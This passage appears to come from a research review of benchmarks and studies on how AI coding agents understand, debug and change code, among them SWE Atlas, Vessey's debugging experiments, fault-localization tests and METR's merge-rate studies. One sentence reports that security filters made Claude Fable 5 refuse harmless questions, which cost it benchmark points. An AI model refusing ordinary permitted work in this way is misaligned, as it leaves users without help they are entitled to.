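Scores for intermediate values may be lower because those questions use a modified program and a special answer format. Knowing a program's purpose may also contribute to the difference. A reader who knows that `pick` sorts a list can find its output by sorting the list with any method, but has to know how the function sorts to describe the list after the third pass. *CoRE* (2026) reports a related finding that eight leading models sometimes gave the right output but described the intermediate steps incorrectly.

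A model that gets better at predicting a program's output doesn't necessarily get better at repairing code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* describes an experiment in which Meta added records of Python program runs to a small model's training data. The model's score on CRUXEval, which tests prediction, rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repair, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Predicting the output may have added so little partly because an agent can run a program to see what it returns.

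### Questions about a whole codebase

SWE Atlas comes closer to what a developer does in the first weeks on a project. It has 124 questions about 11 real software projects, including a mail server and a tool for finding leaked passwords. An agent can read the code, run it and experiment with it, but must not change it. About a third of the questions concern the system's design, and nearly as many concern the cause of puzzling behaviour.

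One question comes from a user of k6, a program that tests how websites perform under heavy traffic. The user noticed that the first request to a site takes some time to connect, while later requests show a connection time of exactly zero. The user suspects a measurement bug, but k6 keeps the connection open and reuses it, so later requests have no connection time to measure. A good answer has to explain this and several other oddities, and tell the user that the suspected bug does not exist.

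Experts list the facts that each answer must contain, about 12 on average, and a language model checks the answer against the list. The agent passes a question only if its answer covers every item. If an agent had a 96% chance of covering each of 12 items, independently, it would pass only about 61% of the questions (0.96^12). Real omissions probably cluster in the harder questions, but a failing answer can still contain most of the explanation.

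Raghavendra and colleagues give an example from SimpleLogin, an email service in which replies sometimes reached the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four test replies and watched one reach the wrong person. This demonstrated the fault and might well have satisfied a colleague who asked the same question. But GPT-5.4 failed because it never tested a reply that matched no contact, a case that was on the list.

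GPT-5.4 led Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* in spring 2026 with 40.8%. Claude Opus 5 now has 63.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra 59.1%. Each figure has a margin of about five points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Some failures are unrelated to comprehension. Security filters made the earlier Fable 5 refuse harmless questions, and Scale Labs counted each refusal as a failure. Fable 5 scored 39.0%, compared with 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

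Scale Labs reports no human baseline, so we can't tell whether an engineer new to these projects would do better. The test also gets little attention in announcements of new models. Berndt and colleagues looked at the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, and found these questions only in OpenAI's.

### Brain responses to confusing code

Some researchers have compared models with people more directly, by testing whether both have trouble with the same code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) used short pieces of valid code that people often misread. In Java, for example, `int R = 3 + V1++;` stores the sum of 3 and `V1` in `R`, then increases `V1` by one. A clearer version does this in two statements. The researchers used 72 pairs of confusing and clean versions.

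Abdelsalam and colleagues measured perplexity using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model. As a language model reads, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The perplexity of the piece that actually follows is one divided by its probability, so a piece with a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. For each program, the researchers took the highest perplexity within the confusing part and the highest within the matching part of the clean version.

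The human data came from an earlier experiment by Bergum and colleagues, in which 24 programmers worked out what short Java programs would produce. Sensors on the scalp recorded electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG), and an eye tracker showed when each person looked at the critical part of the code. Abdelsalam and colleagues measured the signal at the front of the head 0.4 to 0.8 seconds later. In ordinary reading, this signal grows when a word is plausible but unexpected. For instance, people who read about a pearl necklace "for her" expect "collection" and show a stronger response to "birthday".

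The confusing code had higher perplexity than the clean code, meaning the model predicted it less well. Among the confusing versions, code with higher perplexity also tended to produce a stronger brain response, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Among the clean versions, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Five other models gave very similar results.

The researchers also tried using peaks in perplexity to find confusing code automatically. The peaks overlapped with 46 of the 72 confusing parts. But the method flagged almost as many places in the clean programs as in the confusing ones, 112 against 115. Some of the flagged places in the clean programs may still be confusing, since those programs are only clearer than their counterparts. Brain responses to the clean programs were also somewhat stronger where perplexity was higher.

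The correlation of 0.47 is moderate, and each program had at most 12 usable brain recordings. A larger problem is that the model never answered a question about the code. Perplexity measures how unexpected `V1++` is in that position, and a model can assign it a low probability and still correctly explain what it does. Rarity could explain much of the agreement, since people don't often write such expressions and both programmers and models have seen fewer of them. The researchers conclude that models and humans are "similarly confused", but their data support only the weaker claim that the same code is unexpected to both.

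### Predicting programmers' answers

Lehmen and colleagues compared answers instead of brain signals. They used Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained further on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. Most of the experiments used simple tasks, such as memory tests and games of chance, and none involved reading code. If Centaur had learned something general about how people think, it might also predict how they respond to programs.

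Lehmen and colleagues started from a review of 95 articles and ended up with nine studies that had published enough data. Some had asked people what a piece of code would output. Others had asked them to fill in gaps, find syntax errors or rate the code's readability. The researchers gave Centaur the instructions, the code, and each participant's earlier tasks and answers, then measured how much probability it assigned to the person's actual next answer, right or wrong. They did the same with the original Llama.

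Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama overall and in seven of the nine studies. In one study the models did not differ significantly, and in another Llama was slightly ahead. The average penalty for poor predictions was 1.63 for Centaur and 1.85 for Llama, which means that Centaur typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 20% and Llama about 16%. This difference is statistically significant but small.

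Lehmen and colleagues removed parts of the input to find out where Centaur's advantage came from. Centaur's lead over Llama grew when they removed a person's earlier tasks and answers, so Llama had depended on these more than Centaur had. The lead shrank a little when they removed the code. The researchers take this as a sign that Centaur makes better use of the task itself and isn't just copying each person's habits.

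The same experiment also gives reason for caution. Hiding the code made both models' predictions much worse in five studies, as expected if they were using it, but made little difference in the other four. Those four supplied more than half of the answers. In the largest of them, 121 people rated how readable pieces of code looked. A model can predict such ratings fairly well from the usual range of ratings and a person's earlier ones, without understanding the program.

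Centaur's training also didn't help it in one of the three studies of code like `V1++`, the kind Abdelsalam and colleagues used, and it did slightly worse in another. The original Llama made better use of the code in all three. General patterns in human choices may be of little use for understanding this kind of mistake.

### Shared difficulty and shared understanding

Suppose two people read `pick` and both slow down at the line with the swap. One has never seen Python assign two values at once and doesn't know what the line does. The other understands it but wonders why the programmer didn't use Python's built-in `sorted`. A stopwatch, an eye tracker or a brain recording could give similar results for both, although only the first reader failed to understand the line.

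A match between a model's answers and people's can also be misleading. Lehmen and colleagues' measure scores a model on how well it predicts what people said, including their mistakes. A model could score well by reproducing common human errors, even if it was wrong about the code. If it understood every program perfectly and assumed people did too, it would score badly wherever they went wrong. The measure is suitable for predicting which code will trouble programmers, as Lehmen and colleagues propose, but it doesn't test whether Centaur understands programs.

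Small edits like those used to test for plan schemas would give better evidence. If people and a model both changed their answers when `>` became `<` in `pick`, and kept them when only the names changed, they would at least be responding to the same facts about the program. They might still reach their answers in different ways.

### A correct change after very little reading

Suppose the invoicing software has 200,000 lines, and someone asks an agent to show the five most urgent invoices on the home page instead of three. The agent searches for "urgent", finds the code for the page, follows it to `pick`, changes `[:3]` to `[:5]`, runs the tests and submits the change. It has read perhaps 40 lines, and the change is correct.

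The agent was right about how a small part of the program works. It found the number that controls the length of the list and left the sorting alone. For many requests, a human programmer would do no more. But the correct change doesn't show whether the agent had any reason to think that nothing else depended on `pick`.

A second copy of the software could reveal this. In the copy, a program in another folder also calls `pick` to decide which customers receive a reminder, and no test covers the reminders. The same edit would send reminders about two extra invoices each time. An agent that never looked for other uses of `pick` would make the same edit in both copies, and would be right in the original only by luck. An agent that searched the project for `pick(` would find the reminders in seconds and have only a few more lines to read.

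The number of lines read is therefore a poor measure of understanding. Those who read the personnel database's code only as needed failed because they missed connections between its parts. A targeted search can find some of those connections without a full reading. An engineer who had worked on the invoicing software for years might know about the reminders without searching.

Before the tests run, an evaluator could ask the agent, "What else will change when `pick` returns five numbers, and how do you know?" At that point, the agent can't yet learn the answer from a failed test. If it can answer without reopening the project, it understood the connection when it made the change. If it can answer only after another search, it is able to find such connections but hadn't found this one. If it says nothing else will change, without having looked for other uses of `pick`, it was guessing, even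 in the copy where the guess is right.

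## Debugging strategy

Debugging begins when somebody notices a failure, which is a program visibly doing something wrong. The mistake in the code that causes the failure is called the fault. The programmer forms a hypothesis about the cause, gathers evidence, locates the fault, repairs it and checks that the failure is gone. Programmers often repeat some of these steps because the evidence contradicts their first hypothesis or the repair doesn't work.

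Fault localization means finding the code that causes wrong behaviour, and repair means changing the program to correct it. A programmer can find the faulty line without knowing what should replace it, or make the failure disappear with a change somewhere else without ever finding the fault.

### A sales report with one line missing

The most detailed early study of how professionals debug used a program that prints a sales report. In simplified form, it works like this:

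```text
put the first branch's number on the line
for each sale:
    if this branch differs from the last one:
        branch_changed = yes
    if branch_changed = yes:
        put the branch number on the line
        branch_changed = no
    add the sale to the line, print it, then clear it
```

*Expertise in debugging computer programs* (Vessey, 1985) used a program whose report should show a branch number only where a new branch begins. Vessey removed the line that sets `branch_changed` back to "no", so the number appeared beside every sale after the first change of branch. A second version had the same mistake in the code that handles customer numbers, deeper in a set of nested conditions.

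Sixteen programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane took part, eight for each version. They had the code, some input data, the correct report and the faulty one, and they thought aloud as they worked. They traced the program in their heads, and the researcher told them if a proposed repair was wrong.

The faulty report rules out the hypothesis that the program never clears the line after printing it and so leaves old numbers there. If that were the fault, the first branch's number would repeat too, but that part of the report was correct. Even so, half of the eight wrong repairs that people proposed were attempts to clear the line.

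Vessey sorted the programmers into eight experts and eight novices after the session, by how smoothly they had worked. Novices switched between activities more often, returned to the original problem more often, and jumped around more in the code. Experts averaged 15 minutes 40 seconds and novices 28 minutes 3 seconds. All five programmers who proposed a wrong repair were novices. The comparison is partly circular, since people who keep revisiting the same material usually take longer. But the managers' ratings, which depended mainly on years in the job, barely separated fast programmers from slow ones (20:24 against 23:19), and the fastest programmer had been working as one for two weeks.

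Most of the gap between experts and novices came from the harder version. Based on averages of the individual times, experts were faster by about five minutes when the fault concerned branch numbers and by nearly 20 minutes when it concerned customer numbers.

The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices'. Only one person named the right variable as a hypothesis before finding the fault. The experts differed in giving up their guesses more easily. Four of the novices settled on an explanation early and stuck to it, and two of those four proposed one change after another and left the researcher to judge them. Experts tended to read on until they understood how the parts of the program worked together, and then worked out where the fault fit. One novice named the missing line after 13 and a half minutes, but needed another 25 to determine whether it was the cause.

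### How much of the skill is comprehension

In 1986, Gugerty and Olson compared novice and skilled programmers debugging LOGO and Pascal programs that they could run. The skilled programmers were faster and more accurate, while novices often added new bugs as they looked for the original one. The skilled programmers also formed good hypotheses after less study of the code, which conflicts with Vessey's finding about first guesses. Vessey's novices were professionals, though, so the gap in knowledge between the groups was probably smaller.

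Gugerty and Olson concluded that, at least in simple programs, the skilled group did better mainly because they understood the program better. Gilmore argued more broadly in 1991 that debugging skill is largely comprehension. A programmer who knows what a program should do, and can see what it does, will notice where the two differ. On this view, Vessey's experts worked calmly because they were good at understanding programs.

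In Katz and Anderson's 1987 experiments, students who knew Lisp fairly well could usually fix a bug once they had found it, but finding it was harder. They used different search methods for their own bugs and for other people's. The choice of method affected which lines they looked at, but had little effect on whether they recognised a faulty line when they reached it or could correct it.

A programmer's search strategy determines where they look for a bug, and their comprehension determines what they notice there. Strategy matters little in a ten-line program, where anyone can look at every line, but in a program of 100,000 lines, a programmer who perfectly understands each line they read may still never reach the one with the bug.

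Even in small programs, debugging skill depends on more than comprehension. *A Think-Aloud Study of Novice Debugging* (2023) followed three students closely and found that gathering evidence and working methodically also mattered. *Debugging*, a modified replication of Katz and Anderson's work, studied 21 students at seven colleges and universities and found that students with similar training differed greatly in debugging ability.

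### Why benchmarks grade the repair

Most coding benchmarks grade only the final change to the code, mostly because the earlier steps of debugging take more work to grade. Tests can check a repair automatically, and many projects already have them. Grading localization requires agreement on where the fault is, and programmers can often repair a fault in more than one place. In the sales report, for instance, the program could reset `branch_changed` after printing the line instead of before. Grading a hypothesis is harder still, because somebody has to read and judge the agent's working.

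Even a debugging benchmark can have this limit. *DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to plant bugs in solutions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, producing 4,253 faulty programs. A model got credit if its repaired program passed all the tests. GPT-4 repaired 75.0%. Three experienced programmers, who could run the code in ordinary development software, repaired 193 of the 216 bugs they tried (89%) and took about 20 minutes on each.

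The scoring problem remains even though GPT-4 is now obsolete. A model that threw away the faulty program and solved the exercise from scratch would get full marks without finding any bug, while one that found the bug but mistyped the correction would get nothing. Tian and colleagues also gave models the results of running the faulty code, which helped with invalid syntax and undefined names but not with errors of logic. We can't tell from the pass rate whether the models misread those results or understood them and wrote a bad repair.

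In real projects, the bug report may also name the faulty module, as in the Django username task, and the agent can then skip localization.

### 610 faults in short programs

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, avoided these problems by asking agents only to name the faulty line. They started with 150 LeetCode exercises that had correct Python solutions, and kept 144 of them. One solution works out the greatest profit from buying a share and selling it later. With its variables renamed, its faulty version looks like this:

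```python
best, lowest = 0, inf
for price in prices:
    best = max(best, price + lowest)
    lowest = min(lowest, price)
```

The third line adds the lowest price so far when it should subtract it. Other faults changed a number by one, altered a comparison or a negation, used the wrong variable, or made the program return a constant. This produced 610 programs with one fault each. The median length of a correct solution was eight lines for the easy exercises and 19 for the hard ones.

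The researchers then rewrote every program in five ways that left its behaviour unchanged:

- They replaced variable names with single letters.
- They disguised constants, writing `7 - 7` for zero, and split statements into several steps.
- They restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negations, so that `a < b` became something like `not (not (a < b))`.
- They added useless code, conditions that are always true and distracting comments, which made a typical program five times as long.
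- They combined all of these changes and a few more.

They kept a rewritten program only if its correct version still passed every test, its faulty version failed in exactly the same place as before, and undoing the fault made it pass. This left 3,022 rewritten programs.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Qwen 3.8, an open model small enough for them to run themselves. They gave each agent the exercise's description and the faulty program, and told it that there was exactly one bug. Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no tools. In the second, it could run test scripts and use a debugger, which pauses code at a chosen line, shows the values of its variables and moves forward a step at a time. In the third, it had the same tools and an instruction to gather evidence before deciding. With two attempts at every case, there were 65,376 runs.

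| Model | Original programs, no tools | Rewritten, no tools | Rewritten, tools optional | Rewritten, tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |

The agents located nearly every fault without running anything. New names and a fivefold increase in length made almost no difference. If the models had depended on remembering the exact text of published solutions, those changes should have made them find fewer faults.

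The losses came mainly from the two kinds of rewriting that included double negations. When Luna or Qwen missed a fault in such a program that it had found in the original, it identified a doubly negated condition as the fault about 70% of the time, although those conditions made up fewer than 8% of the lines. The mistake is understandable because the agents were looking for a fault, some of the real faults were added or missing negations, and a condition with two negations looks like tampering. Running the code shows that such a condition works, and the encouraged agents did avoid most of these errors.

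To get that improvement, agents with the instruction used 15 to 27 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and took five to eight times as long on rewritten programs. GPT-6.1 Sol went from about 5 seconds to 40 without gaining any accuracy, and it did better without tools than either of the other models did with them.

When the tools were optional, agents used the debugger in only 0.2 to 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs. GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen instead gathered evidence by running their own short test scripts in nearly every run. Luna used no tool in 88% of runs but still did better than when tools were unavailable. Nearly half of that gain came from runs in which it called no tool, so running code can't explain that part. Because agents chose when to use tools, comparing runs with and without tool use mixes the tools' effect with the difficulty of the program.

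The figures depend somewhat on the grading. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it names any line of a faulty statement that the rewriting had split up. If only the exact line counts, Luna's score on rewritten programs without tools drops from 96.7% to 89.4%. The more generous rule seems fair, because the researchers checked 135 answers that were correct only under that rule, and the agent had explained the actual fault in 133 of them.

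The larger limitation is that the exercises and their solutions had been public for at least two years, and every agent saw the original description. A model could therefore recognise the exercise, recall how people usually solve it, and look for the line that doesn't fit. PROUST, a 1980s system that compared students' programs with a library of plans, found errors in much the same way. Human experts use this debugging skill too, but it works best when the reader knows exactly what the program should do. Daxerer and colleagues say that their results don't carry over directly to projects with many files, vague requirements or faults that span several statements.

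### Results from weaker models

Earlier studies of the same abilities reported much worse results. Haroon and colleagues also rewrote programs without changing their behaviour, and found that models then missed 78% of the faults they had located in the originals. Li and colleagues found that models produced 49% fewer correct repairs after rewriting, and that many of the attempted repairs changed useless code that the researchers had inserted. Daxerer and colleagues, who recount both results, point out that most of Haroon's models dated from around March 2025 and that the programs averaged 250 lines. The newer study changed both the models and the program length, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Luna and Qwen still blame code that only looks odd, as the models in Li's study did, but far less often.

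Sackman, Erikson and Grant's *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* found in the 1960s that programmers debugged faster with direct access to a computer. Early language models, however, often did worse with a debugger. In debug-gym, a 2025 test environment for agents, access to Python's standard debugger lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reason at length before they answer. In a test of another system, InspectCoder, direct use of the debugger cut the rate of successful repairs from 67.9% to 25.7%.

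These results come from models that couldn't use the debugger well. In the 2026 experiment, Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol used the debugger in every run when told to gather evidence, and their accuracy did not collapse. On short programs, a debugger no longer confuses the best agents, but they rarely need one.

### Faults in large systems

A standard debugger steps through a program one line at a time, which is slow in a large project even for an agent that can use it. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A function that works out which inputs of a model affect which outputs gave wrong answers when one model contained another, without crashing or showing an error message.

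An agent without a debugger reproduced the wrong answer, changed some code on a guess, ran the program again and got the same wrong answer. This is close to what Vessey's two most erratic novices did. A second agent had Python's debugger and ran 29 commands in it without clear progress.

Xiang and colleagues built a debugger that reports on a whole function call at once, including its inputs, its outputs and the values that changed during the call. In their example, an agent uses it to see that correct data enters a helper function and a wrong table comes out. The agent then looks inside that function and finds a line that fills part of the table with ones instead of copying the values. When they added the debugger to two existing agents, the number of tasks solved rose by 6.2 to 18.5%.

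The two failed attempts used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly a year and a half old when the study appeared, so current agents may not get stuck in this way. The gains do show that how an agent gathers evidence can matter in a large project. But they are gains in finished repairs, so they don't show how much came from better localization and how much from better use of what the agent found.

Samir and Rahman (2026), in *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition*, scored bug localization directly, using 591 bug reports from 15 software systems. They modelled their system, CogniGent, on how developers debug. One agent proposes several possible causes, others test each cause by following the relevant function calls through the code, and a final agent weighs the evidence and ranks the suspected bug locations.

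One bug report was about HBase, a database. HBase makes a safety copy of a table before restoring it and should delete the copy afterwards, but sometimes the copy remained. When the restoration fails and HBase successfully goes back to the safety copy, the function raises an error to report the failure and exits before reaching the instruction that deletes the copy. The bug report contained no names from the code. A search for matching words ranked the faulty function 87th, an earlier agent ranked it 8th, and CogniGent ranked it first.

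Samir and Rahman's main measures give higher scores to systems that place faulty code near the top of their lists. One of them, mean reciprocal rank, divides 1 by the rank of the first correct answer, so eighth place scores 1/8, and averages the results over all the reports. CogniGent scored 25 to 54% higher on this measure than existing methods. CogniGent differed from those methods in several ways besides its use of hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of that strategy. But it shows that a reader can locate some faults in large systems without running them, if the reader follows the right path through the code.

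Some faults are harder to diagnose by reading the code. Suppose a website sells the last ticket to a concert twice. Two customers click at almost the same moment, each request reads "1 left" before the other has changed it to 0, and both sales go through. An experienced reader may recognise this danger in the code, but a large system can contain many places where the same thing could happen. Finding the one that caused the double sale requires records of what happened and when.

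Intermittent failures also make repairs harder to check. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts, an unrepaired program will pass 100 attempts in a row about 90% of the time (0.999^100). It takes about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. A benchmark that runs each hidden test once would nearly always pass the unrepaired program. SWE-bench kept only tasks in which at least one test failed before the repair and passed after it, which favours faults that appear on every run.

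The cause of an outage may not be in the code. A full disk, an expired security certificate or a recently changed setting can stop a correct program. An agent that scores 99.9% at spotting wrong lines of code has not yet shown that it can diagnose these problems. Diagnosing them requires deciding which logs and measurements to check, and in what order, often before anyone knows which program is responsible.

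### Whether agents need the experts' strategy

Experts may debug well because of their strategy, but agents that don't follow it may still be skilled at debugging.

The claim about experts is only partly right. Vessey's experts worked differently, but Vessey classified them as experts by how they worked, and Gugerty and Olson attributed a similar advantage to comprehension. In Davies's rainfall experiment, two groups of students with different strengths found almost the same share of errors. The evidence for strategy is strongest when the search is long, as in the harder version of the sales report.

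Debugger use is the wrong measure of an agent's debugging strategy, though the claim about agents usually rests on how rarely they use one. Vessey's programmers had no debugger. Their strategy was to keep several explanations open and to understand the program as a whole, and a list of tool calls can't show whether an agent did that. Even an agent without tools can trace a program in its written reasoning. Qwen spent over a minute on a typical rewritten program before it answered. There is also evidence that agents test ideas in larger projects. When GPT-5.4 investigated replies that went to the wrong SimpleLogin users, it built a test database and reproduced the fault, although it left one case unchecked.

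Even if both claims were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because there may be other ways to find a fault. There clearly are for short programs with exact descriptions. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99.9% of the faults without running any code, so no change of strategy could improve that result much. It can therefore locate faults in such programs, even if it doesn't do so in the way that humans do.

The argument could still be right for large systems, but it needs different evidence. Its supporters would have to show that current agents fail there because they look in the wrong places or stick with a wrong hypothesis, and not because the requirements were unclear or the repair was difficult. They would also have to show that the same model does better when made to search differently. Xiang and colleagues come closest to showing this, but they used an old model and did not score localization separately.

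A direct test would plant new faults in a large project and ask agents for a hypothesis before they run anything. Some faults would resemble the one in the sales report, with an obvious explanation that a careful look at the output rules out. Evaluators could separately record whether the agent drops that explanation, whether it locates the fault, and whether its repair works.

*Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) shows what a human baseline for a debugging test might look like. The researchers had 12 software engineers work on 27 real errors in C programs, and separately collected the engineers' fault locations, explanations and repairs. The errors and their repairs have been public for years, so a fair comparison with current models would need new errors and another group of engineers.

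## Knowledge of a codebase and judgement about changes to it

An engineer who has maintained a program for five years can often guess where a fault is from the bug report alone, while an equally talented newcomer has to search for it. Programmers who change jobs can still use their pattern recognition, code reading and debugging strategy, but their knowledge of a particular program is of little use anywhere else. Programmers with this knowledge are called high-context, and those without it low-context.

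The same knowledge matters once the code works, because someone has to decide whether the change belongs in the project. A maintainer may reject a correct repair because it duplicates existing code or conflicts with a feature planned for next year.

### Naur's theory of a program

The computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic account of this knowledge in a 1985 essay, *Programming as Theory Building*. He argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that developers build as they work, and that the code and its documentation record only part of that understanding. He called it a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

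A developer who has the theory of a program knows how its parts relate to the world outside it, why each part is the way it is, and where a new demand would fit. In the invoicing software, a developer can find out why `pick` returns three invoices by searching, but perhaps only someone who was there would know that the home page used to show ten and that the staff ignored it.

In Naur's main example, a group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice from the original group. Even so, several of their proposals were patches that would have ruined the design, and they bypassed facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. The original group saw the problem immediately and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after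 other programmers had worked on the compiler without the original group's advice, the original structure was still visible but was no longer useful.

Naur described the second group as highly motivated and blamed their problems on not understanding the program's theory rather than on weak programming. He concluded that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone, and that a new team should often write a new program instead.

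That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which comes from a few industrial projects that Naur knew and includes no measurements. Many open-source projects have also continued after their founders left. Naur did think newcomers could acquire the theory by working closely with people who already had it, which is roughly what happens when maintainers review a new contributor's changes.

### What developers count as expertise

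Developers consider expertise to include much more than coding. For a 2015 study, Li, Ko and Zhu interviewed 59 experienced engineers at Microsoft and identified 53 attributes of great engineers, including knowledge of customers and of the organisation, and the ability to see how a detail affects the whole system. Baltes and Diehl surveyed 335 developers for a 2018 study and proposed a theory of expertise that distinguishes general knowledge from task-specific knowledge.

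These studies show what developers value, but neither tested whether engineers with the listed attributes make better changes. Baltes and Diehl also found that developers' ratings of their own expertise depended on context, and that experience was not always associated with expertise. Self-report is especially weak evidence about the knowledge that interested Naur, because a developer who has always followed an unwritten rule may never have noticed it.

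### Five-minute fixes that took outsiders over an hour

Timing people gives more direct evidence. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made six tasks from five issues in one of METR's internal projects, splitting one issue in two. The project's maintainers had already done this work as part of their jobs. Outside contractors then tried it, and maintainers graded the results as they would grade a colleague's change. A score of 1 meant they could merge the change (add it to the project) as it was, 0.75 meant they had only minor complaints, and 0.25 meant it needed small changes first.

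The paper's summary is that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. It gives both times for only four tasks:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

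The lowest ratio comes from a change that wasn't ready to merge, so finishing the job would have taken the contractor even longer. The other three ratios come from jobs that took a maintainer five minutes.

The extra time varies much less than the ratio. Contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer on every task, which suggests that getting to know the project takes a roughly fixed amount of time. If so, the extra time matters less on longer tasks. An extra 90 minutes on a four-hour task would give a ratio of about 1.4. But longer tasks may involve more of the project and so require more knowledge of it. A task that took a maintainer 235 minutes could have helped to settle this, but the paper gives no contractor time for it.

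Some of the delay had little to do with the codebase. Contractors asked what DVC was (a tool for managing versions of data) and needed a reminder about bootstrapping, a statistical method. According to Kwa and colleagues, models already knew such things but struggled with the larger context of a real project. In about 30 attempts, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never completed Issue 11, which required simple comments in ten files. Those models are long obsolete, but the cause of a delay still matters for METR's time horizons, which mostly rely on contractors' times, because a contractor may be slow for reasons that don't apply to a model.

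Familiarity also seems to affect judgement. When different people graded the same solutions, maintainers' scores correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. The contractors had less of a shared idea of what made a change to this project acceptable.

### Merge decisions on changes that pass the tests

METR first compared automatic scoring with a full review in 2025. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects and passed the tests on 38% of them. METR's reviewers judged none of its changes ready to merge. Even the changes that passed typically needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, because they lacked proper tests or documentation, or had poor code quality. The tasks were large, with human-written changes averaging more than 500 lines, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

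In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers made the decisions: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where human-written changes averaged only 17 lines. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the changes. METR included the 31 that failed to see whether the tests rejected good work, and found that they had done so for only one of 27 issues.

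The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without being told who or what had written any change. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' decisions than by the tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

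The gap's existence is more certain than its size. The study included only 47 human-written changes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models, but the human programmers had an advantage too because their changes had already been through review and may have looked familiar.

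Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not properly fix the reported problem. Only the first group clearly involves conventions. The others include ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, so the 24-point gap does not measure how much models lack knowledge of a codebase. The reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 was accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were purely about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

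METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its changes after review, as human developers usually do, so the study measured how often a first draft was ready to merge. The models it used are now more than a year old, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode around the decision whether to merge a code change. The original version has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. An agent receives a short request and the project's general guidelines on testing and style, but not the grading criteria.

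Ordinary tests check whether the change works, and a language model can adapt them if the agent has chosen a different function name. This addresses a problem in SWE-bench Verified, where correct repairs failed because they didn't use the name `get_annotation`. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how much it may change. A language model assesses code quality against written criteria.

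Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that fails one. Such a change scores zero. Otherwise, a change's score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

The score is therefore lower than the share of changes that a maintainer would accept, unless every accepted change meets all the weighted criteria. Suppose 60 of 100 changes clear all the blockers and meet three-quarters of the weighted criteria on average. The pass rate is 60%, but the score is 45%.

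The current version has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 28.6% for Grok 4.7 and 26.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four had scored between 47 and 55% on the previous version. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

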